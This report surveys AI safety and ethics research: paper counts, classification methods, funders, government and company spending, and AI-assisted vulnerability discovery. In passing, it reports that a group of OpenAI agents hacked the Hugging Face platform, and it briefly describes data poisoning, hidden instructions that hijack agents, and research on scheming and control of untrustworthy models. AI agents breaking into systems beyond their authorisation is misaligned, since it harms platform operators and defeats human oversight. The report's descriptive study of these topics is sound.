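Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and supplied about three-quarters of the papers. Three cover language processing. The other three specialise in ethics and society and supplied only 2.5%. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort every paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability and explanation of narrow or deployed models, or everything else. They chose this over a keyword search because the same word can mean different things. "Alignment", for example, can mean fitting an AI system to human values or lining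 up two images.

The model was instructed to keep borderline ethics or safety papers, which left 8,374 candidates. A second model from the same family reread them with longer instructions and scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that mentioned either only in passing, which left 6,408.

The researchers built this dataset to test an argument that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and they stated in advance which results would count against it. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The researchers acknowledge that this result is partly due to their definitions, which put most research on social bias in language models under ethics. Research on hate-speech filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English therefore counts as ethics, even though the filters are a safety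 measure.

### What safety researchers study

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 2,328 safety papers from three of the same conferences between 2019 and 2026, not including the last conference of 2026. Safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, up from 6.1% in 2025.

| Type of research | What researchers do | Silva and Oduro | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
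|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people intend | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Help a model withstand inputs designed to fool it | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers against harmful use | 124 | 199 |
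| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people can't easily check | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | Test whether a model misleads people about its aims | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 11 | 55 |
| Control | Limit the damage that an untrustworthy model could do | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | Study how AI could help someone make a biological weapon | 1 | 3 |
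| Everything else | Includes monitoring, policy and theory | 209 | 166 |

Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers are on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Another 28 papers, or 1.3%, are on deception, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risk. They conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

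The 28 papers cover only four specialised topics, so they probably leave out some research motivated by catastrophic risk. Nobody has counted all of that research. Each paper has one main topic in the data, so a paper on finding hidden goals inside a model would probably count as interpretability, even if the researchers' only concern was a model that deceives people. The LessWrong count has 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3%. Its two extra years, 2019 and 2026, may explain part of the difference, but these topics are a very small part of the published work in both counts.

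The focus of safety research has changed as language models have spread. In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal goal-directed system would behave, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, though the earlier share was only six of 34 papers.

### What ethics researchers study

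| Area of ethics | What it includes | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Unequal decisions about jobs or loans, stereotypes, systems that work worse for some groups | 1,778 | 42.1% |
| Privacy and surveillance | Protecting personal data; only 27 papers are on surveillance and policing | 976 | 23.1% |
| Information, society and values | Philosophy, copyright, misinformation, environmental effects | 723 | 17.1% |
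| Accountability, participation, law and auditing | Explaining and challenging decisions, involving affected people, regulation, outside checks | 749 | 17.7% |

Misinformation has 187 papers, or 4.4% of ethics research and less than 0.3% of all papers the conferences accepted. Military AI has no category of its own under either safety or ethics. Cybersecurity is split, with attacks on language models counted as safety and attacks on narrow image-recognition models counted as reliability. Silva and Oduro's figures can therefore be used to compare safety with ethics, but they show little about how research divides among all five areas.

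The two fields also use different evidence. Nearly all safety papers (94%) rely on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and only about 1% of safety papers involve studies of people. Silva and Oduro also report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This second comparison exaggerates the difference because their coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be coded as not mentioning any.

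### Did safety really overtake ethics?

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by running a sample through a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding whether to keep them as candidates. They agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the final count. Agreement there was 85%, but some agreement always happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

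κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. Chance agreement is high because most candidates pass the test, so two careless coders who passed nearly everything would often agree. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disagreements on this label and sided with the original model in 29. That is reassuring, but reviewing only disagreements could not reveal papers that both models got wrong.

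Safety led overall by 69 papers out of 2,495 in 2025, which is small compared with this uncertainty. A slightly different rule about what counts as central could reverse that lead. Silva and Oduro's conclusion is much better supported for the seven general and language conferences, where safety had 1,255 papers that year and ethics had 836. The growth of safety is also well supported, because no plausible labelling error would explain a 38-fold increase.

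The balance also depends on which conferences are counted. Silva and Oduro included three that specialise in ethics but none that specialise in security. Ethics papers appear across all the conferences, whereas 97% of safety papers appear at the general and language conferences. This separation is part of what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) call a "responsible AI divide".

The count also leaves out journals, workshops, company reports and preprints (papers posted online without peer review). According to the LessWrong post, a large part of AI safety research appears only there. This probably matters most for the rarest topics. For example, a company that tests whether its new model could help to make a weapon may publish the result only in its own report on the model. The count misses some ethics research too, for example in law journals, and nobody has measured which field it undercounts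 more.

### What a broader definition changes

Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. If researchers make an X-ray-reading program work more dependably when a hospital buys a new scanner, Silva and Oduro class the paper under reliability, although many engineers would call it safety.

The effect is large. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that included robustness and explanation, and found a nearly even split between safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of those papers to their own data, which makes it possible to compare the definitions on the same papers:

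| Whose labels | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller, with explainability counted as safety | 2,226 | 2,091 |
| Silva and Oduro, with reliability counted as safety | about 1,510 | about 1,940 |
| Silva and Oduro, narrow safety only | about 680 | about 1,940 |

The approximate figures are calculated from published percentages, and the papers missing from the lower two rows fall outside both fields. Changing the definition of safety moves the ratio of ethics to safety papers from almost equal to nearly three to one. The two teams mostly agreed on what ethics research is, but not on what safety research is. Silva and Oduro's model classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers as safety. The 4,317 papers are not a representative sample, because Roytburg and Miller first selected papers by keyword, so these ratios should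 not be used to correct the totals for all ten conferences.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) searched for keywords in papers from six of Silva and Oduro's ten conferences. It counted 1,521 papers on "responsible AI" in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic with 641 papers, followed by fairness (462), transparency (405) and privacy (248). A paper can count under several topics, so the four figures add up to more than the total. Security and safety comes first partly because the report counts fairness and privacy separately, and together those two could have as many as 710 papers.

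According to Stanford HAI, the share of responsible AI papers at the four general machine learning conferences has stayed at around 8% since 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of narrow safety research. Work on reliability and explanation may have shrunk as work on language models grew, or the keywords used to count papers may miss newer terms such as "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions).

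### Beyond the AI conferences

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead grouped publications into clusters according to which papers cite each other, then mapped how strongly the clusters are connected. The advantage is that a cluster reflects what researchers read and build on, regardless of how they word their abstracts.

CSET used the map to look for three kinds of safety research. Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail in unusual conditions or under attack. Interpretability research examines what happens inside models, and reward learning research studies systems that learn what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective. CSET chose these areas itself and said the list was not exhaustive, so the map can show how the three areas developed but not whether they are larger than fairness or misinformation research.

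CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later adopted a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects, including work on bias, robustness and explanation. The definition excludes most privacy research, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and indirect effects such as AI destabilising a government. ETO therefore counts a method for making a hiring program fairer as safety research, whereas Silva and Oduro count it as ethics.

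ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Newer figures on ETO's *AI safety* page imply a total of about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024, since the 11,829 articles with American authors made up 21% of all the articles. That is more than 25 times Silva and Oduro's total for a similar period, but far below the nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine that ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports for the same years.

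Cybersecurity seems to get far more attention in this wider literature than at the AI conferences. The same calculation using ETO's *AI + cybersecurity* page gives about 55,000 articles, almost as many as for AI safety in ETO's broad sense. Using ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page, it gives about 33,000 articles on attacks against machine learning systems and defences against them. These totals can overlap with each other and with the safety total, so adding them could count some articles more than once. They cover only articles in English.

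Authors in China publish the most on adversarial machine learning, and authors in the United States publish the most on AI safety. Between 2019 and 2024, China's annual output on adversarial machine learning doubled. American output on that topic fell by 9%, while American output on AI safety rose by 66%. A funder who looked only at American work could easily underestimate how much security research exists.

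### What AI companies publish

Companies have access to the most capable models and to records of how people use them, so the topics they choose to research matter more than one would expect from the number of papers they publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five leading AI companies and six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

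Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers increasingly concentrate on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing. The companies' attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, has declined. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features. University researchers can't easily fill these gaps because they seldom see data on how people use commercial systems. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers more access to this data.

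The LessWrong post has newer figures for individual companies. Of the safety papers it covers, 107 include researchers at Google DeepMind, 74 include researchers at OpenAI and 51 include researchers at Anthropic. These figures include papers where a single company researcher joined a university team. Google DeepMind led only 42 papers, fewer than MATS (48), a training programme for safety researchers, or Mila (46), an AI institute in Quebec. These rankings are rough because the classifier used a looser standard for counting non-commercial organisations as leading a paper.

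Different companies rank highest under ETO's broad definition. Microsoft published 326 articles between 2019 and 2024, IBM published 241 and Amazon 194, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. Large technology companies publish a lot of research on robustness, explanation and bias in ordinary products, which the narrow definition excludes.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The total was about 400 in 2022.

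The estimate covers organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. One commenter thought it left out dozens of organisations and was probably much too low. The estimate also leaves out many academics. In the LessWrong count, only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be checked were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. If the two lists of organisations are similar, most people who write safety papers are missing from the headcount, and dividing papers by staff would give a meaningless figure for productivity.

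Paper counts, in turn, leave out much of what the staff do. Nearly half of the people in the estimate work on governance, advocacy and other non-technical tasks, but only 27 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection are on policy, governance or strategy. Someone who advises a parliament or negotiates a testing agreement may never submit a paper to a machine learning conference.

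## Who pays for work on accidents, catastrophic risks and ethics?

A few private donors pay for much of the independent research on catastrophic risks from AI. One of them, Coefficient Giving, supplied about 72% of the money in the fullest available list of funders for 2025. The main pledge for work closer to AI ethics is $500m over five years from ten American foundations. It comes to far less per year, and the foundations have announced few grants from it so far. Governments and AI companies pay for both kinds of work, but their figures are incomplete. Companies probably pay for most ordinary accident prevention, such as making self-driving cars brake reliably, from their engineering budgets, and there is no total for this spending.

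### The main philanthropic funders

The list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors pay for projects directly, so it appears on its own list. When a funder supports several causes, Manifund tries to count only AI safety, mostly in the narrow sense.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
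|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own allocation for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its main 2026 round |
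| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m | $40m | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | $11m | Grants up to November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10m | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
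| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations up to November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz as well. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Schmidt Sciences pays mainly for academic research.

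The 2025 column adds up to about $566m and the 2026 column to about $1.85bn. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to provide two-thirds of the 2026 total. The table leaves out many smaller funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08m in 2025. Manifund's separate database, Trace, had recorded $3.5bn from more than 800 funders by November 2026, with grants going back to 2007.

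### Why the totals are rough

The $409m for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two public lists of grants, $324.3m from a fund for AI and $85.0m from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, which may include some grants that have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of $351m for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of grants.

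The public lists also lag behind funding decisions. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $352m in August 2026 alone and was on track to commit more than $1bn over the year, but by autumn the lists showed only about $287m for the year. A reader could easily have concluded from them that giving had slowed. The lists omitted Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160m to a new research organisation called Resolution.

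Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6m over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. If part of that money pays for BlueDot's grants, it counts in both rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77m of its 2026 grants through Manifund, which had handled $7.05m by November. Manifund thinks such repeats hardly affect the overall picture, which is reasonable because the rows at the bottom of the table are small.

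Adding a recipient's announced total to a donor's reported grants can cause larger errors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received commitments of more than $30m in 2025 and lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A grant record from September 2025, copied in Longterm Wiki (2026), shows $28.7m from Coefficient Giving alone. That grant is probably most of the $30m, so adding the two figures would give nearly $59m instead of about $30m.

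The same grant lasts three years and pays for about $9.6m of work a year, but a list organized by award date counts the full amount in 2025. Funding therefore looks higher than it is in a year when several long grants are awarded, and lower than it is the next year.

Forecasts are even less reliable. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview would give $350m in 2026, but Manifund later cut that forecast to $200m. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived and the pledge is no longer on its website.

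### Pledged, approved and paid

A donor first announces a sum, then approves particular grants, and later transfers the money, often in instalments. News reports may quote any of these amounts. The OpenAI Foundation's figures differ widely. At the end of 2025 it held shares in OpenAI, and rights to more, worth about $167bn, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41m in 2025.

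According to press coverage cited by Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815m and approved agreements for more than $750m by late September 2026, but had paid out nearly $200m. In early December, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) put approvals over the previous eight months at $1bn and payments at several hundred million dollars.

It is hard to tell how much of this is for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's priority programmes include one for "AI resilience" and one for the life sciences. The resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130m of resilience grants. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't yet inspect the grants behind Manifund's $250m estimate.

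The foundation has given more detail about its other programmes. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125m for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community non-profits that are receiving another $50m. Readers can therefore infer little about the foundation's spending on safety from a headline about its first billion dollars.

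### What the money buys

The largest safety grants pay for technical research. Resolution, under Geoffrey Irving, will work on rigorous approaches to alignment. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling untrustworthy models. OpenAI had brought in Redwood to help investigate how a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

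Research on control hardly appears in the conference counts, perhaps because independent laboratories publish elsewhere.

Other grants pay for information and policy. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68m over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four. Policy grants tend to be smaller. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation, in partnership with Macroscopic, offered about $10m for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most of the grants were to be between $100,000 and $2m.

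Training programmes divide their money into much smaller grants. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 95 grants to people changing careers, worth $5.65m in total (about $59,000 each on average), and 1,181 "rapid grants" worth $3.5m (about $3,000 each). FAR.AI plans to use its $30m to double its research team from 15 to at least 30, start a governance team, train more than 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops.

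Biosecurity has separate funding, although it overlaps with AI safety when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Coefficient Giving spent $30m on biosecurity in 2024, $65m in 2025 and more than $150m in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Schmidt Sciences and the others publish no comparable split, so there is no reliable breakdown of philanthropic funding between accidents, misuse and structural risk.

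### When one donor pays for most of a field

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He argues that donors can support ideas too strange for voters or markets, and that they did so with AI safety a decade before it became popular. Concentrated funding can also be approved quickly. Coefficient Giving first discussed an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety and approved $10m for it 12 days later. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

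The drawback is that a few people decide which projects exist. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for founders of new safety organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who wants to start an organisation that audits hiring software has to seek support elsewhere. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its growth, so a good proposal may fail because nobody has time to assess it.

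A large donor can also redirect people who already work in a field. The encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving* quotes critics who complain that the organization's biosecurity grants are "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and focusing it on extremely unlikely disasters. Their complaint doesn't show that the experts' earlier work was more useful. But the same could happen in AI safety, since a researcher who takes a well-paid post on loss of control has less time for accidents in hospitals.

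The field's dependence on its funders also leaves it vulnerable when one of them collapses. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32m to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 survey with later updates. The fund closed that November when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt, and the bankruptcy forced many recipients to return money.

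The field now has more funders, but they are less independent than the table suggests. Moskovitz supplied $29.0m of the $63.1m that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and promised about $5m for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving is trying to widen its donor base. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200m from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. That was about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

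The next large donors will probably be people who made their money from AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, and the company has pledged 5% of its own, worth about $75bn at that price. Stan (2026) linked the next surge of safety money to the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

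The company's pledge, however, is mainly for causes other than safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will continue its safety research inside the company and wants the new fund to make other kinds of giving possible. Anthropic mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one potential use. Staff can give their own money to whatever they like, and nobody knows how much of it will go to safety.

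Safety work that depends on this wealth would lose income if AI shares fell. Donors might also hesitate to support rules that would reduce the value of their holdings. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect its finances.

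### Who pays for ethics and public-interest work?

AI ethics has no equivalent of Manifund's list. The nearest thing to a large common fund is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. It launched in October 2025 with a pledge of $500m over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes its aim as reducing developers' control over how AI evolves.

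The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Under security, it mentions driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so the coalition covers some accident risk as well as ethics. The coalition also covers subjects that few people would call safety, such as artists' rights over their work.

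Under the pledge, each foundation makes grants from its own budget, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages charitable money, runs a pooled fund. The fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, to organisations including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3m went to a project, led by the research institute Data & Society, that will consult communities in public libraries.

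These awards account for $8m of the $18m headline figure. The other $10m was for a competition that hadn't opened yet. Humanity AI (2026) opened it on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. It limited the call to community-led projects on three of the five priorities, leaving out democracy and security.

The $8m is 1.6% of the $500m pledge, but the foundations' own grants could be much larger. The coalition's announcements include no running total for those grants, so we can't tell from them whether Humanity AI is on schedule. They also don't specify how much of the $500m is additional to what the foundations would have spent anyway.

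If it pays in full, it will provide an average of $100m a year, less than a fifth of what Manifund records for catastrophic-risk funders in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the $100m also covers arts and education, and Manifund's total includes grants that will take years to spend. It also leaves out most of the money behind ethics research. The main AI conferences accepted nearly as many ethics papers as safety papers in 2025, so ethics researchers must have other funding, presumably mostly university salaries and public research grants.

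Public funding for fairness research has become less secure in the United States. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American agency for basic research, and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI worth $20m over three years. In April 2025 the NSF began ending grants that didn't fit its new priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation. It is unclear how much AI fairness research this stopped.

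### Governments

The British government made the largest early commitment of public money to an AI safety body. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* records that the government announced £100m in April 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute. The £100m was initial funding, not an annual budget.

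The institute's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers from a pool of more than £27m of public and private money. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences among the backers, but no source gives each backer's share. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That value is far larger than the Alignment Project's pool, but researchers can't pay salaries with computing time, and providing it may cost NVIDIA much less than $250 million.

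The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with less money, and Congress allowed up to $10m for it in 2024. It also works with AI Forge, a joint programme of the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI Forge pays for university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, and its second call offered one-year awards of about $1.5m. The NSF had earlier planned to spend $20m on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5m came from Open Philanthropy. Counting the whole programme as government spending and Open Philanthropy's grant as philanthropy would count that $5m twice.

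Institutes elsewhere differ too much for a simple ranking. The European Union's AI Office tests and studies models but also enforces the AI Act, so its budget covers more than safety research. Singapore built its institute on an existing research centre that had received S$50m in 2022 for work on digital trust. Private donors also support work in both regions. Astralis, for example, has supported the Singapore AI Safety Hub and a European team at the Institute for Law & AI.

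Berger told Smith that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and suggested that philanthropy could train experts whom regulators might later hire. Donors would then influence public institutes as well as independent ones, because they would have chosen what the future officials learned.

### AI companies

The most useful estimate of company spending is an old one. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated what four companies' safety teams would cost if they were non-profits:

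annual cost ≈ safety staff × gross salary × 2

The doubling covers taxes, offices, travel and computing. The survey assumed Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety staff at about $600,000 each and got a range of $6m to $32m. Its estimate for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the much smaller Conjecture together was $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m.

The survey describes this estimate as probably too low, because companies use far more computing power than non-profits. Computing costs and the companies have also grown enormously since then. A current estimate would need the size of each company's safety team and the team's share of computing power, neither of which companies routinely publish. It would also need a rule for counting work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions.

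In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received that share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. The pledge had no public schedule, so outsiders could not tell during those ten months whether the company was keeping it.

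Companies had already cut ethics staff. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven just before the layoffs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. A list of closures can exaggerate the decline in ethics work, because a company that closes one team may keep others or move the team's tasks to them.

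Companies also make grants to outside researchers, but these have been small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners and a little over $10m. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 of more than 100 applicants shared about $5m in one round. One of the fund's philanthropic partners, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, also belongs to Humanity AI, so the two groups of donors overlap. The AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down. Larger company commitments are often in kind, such as the $1bn of subsidised products, training and support for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

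### Growth since 2014, and what the surveys left out

In 2014 two institutes did nearly all the work on risks from superintelligence and spent $1.75m between them, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending rose to $3.3m in 2015 and $6.6m in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme.

According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the three main philanthropic funders gave about $80m in 2023, with $46m from Open Philanthropy, about $30m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4m from the Long-Term Future Fund. Two years later, the total on Manifund's list was about $566m, partly because more funders were counted. But much of the growth is real, since Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025.

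Spending can rise without any increase in work. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned that if a researcher leaves a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI, the recorded cost of their work may rise tenfold, although the field has gained nobody. The Centre also tried to count money when researchers spent it, whereas lists of grants usually record it when donors award it.

Both surveys left out ethics by design. The 2017 survey covered only organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligence, and excluded near-term policy. The 2023 survey excluded fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs, because its author considered research on existential risk more neglected and more important in the long run. That may be true, but the survey can't show whether catastrophic risk is more neglected than fairness, because it didn't count the money for fairness.

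Estimates of academia's contribution to AI safety depend heavily on the definition used. In the 2023 survey, they range from $220,000 to $64m a year. The low figure includes only academics in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. The high figure, about 290 times as large, adds other researchers' work on related topics.

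## What counts as AI cybersecurity work, and who pays for it?

AI cybersecurity includes three kinds of work: protecting AI systems from attack, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI to find and fix flaws in ordinary software. Companies will pay to protect themselves, so a lot of the money goes to commercial products and services rather than safety research. Software that everyone shares has fewer paying customers, and in 2026 AI found flaws in it much faster than people could check and repair them.

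### Three kinds of work

An AI model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its restrictions. An attacker may also poison the data a model learns from so that it misbehaves in situations the attacker chooses. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions hidden in them.

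Developers can protect weights with familiar methods, such as strictly limiting who has access. Hidden instructions are harder to stop because the model receives both its user's request and the outside text as words, and nobody has found a completely reliable way to make it follow only the request.

The ordinary software around a model can have flaws too. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Software makers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but not yet for many of those it had reported privately.

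Defending against attackers who use AI includes filtering fraudulent messages, watching for break-ins and responding faster. Much of this would be worth doing anyway. For example, Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5m transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank needed to stop the transfer whether or not the criminal had used AI.

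Using AI to find flaws can protect programs that contain no AI, such as web browsers, so many people would call it cybersecurity rather than AI safety. Protecting AI systems has the most in common with safety in the narrow sense, because careful work on a model's behaviour is of little use once someone has stolen the weights. An announcement of funding for "AI security", the term the British institute adopted in 2025, could refer to any of the three kinds of work.

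### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

Security organisations number publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

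Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching explains most of what the company sees. But part of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub, which hosts software projects, and VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and added old records. More organisations may also be issuing CVE numbers. The doubling therefore doesn't mean software became twice as unsafe in a year, and many of the flaws had probably been there for a long time.

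Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026, and says the share has stayed stable. The website Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a percentage, because wider access to CVE numbers increases the total number of recorded flaws without increasing the number of attacks. Attackers also use old flaws. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that 39% of the flaws added to one list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 dated from 2024 or earlier.

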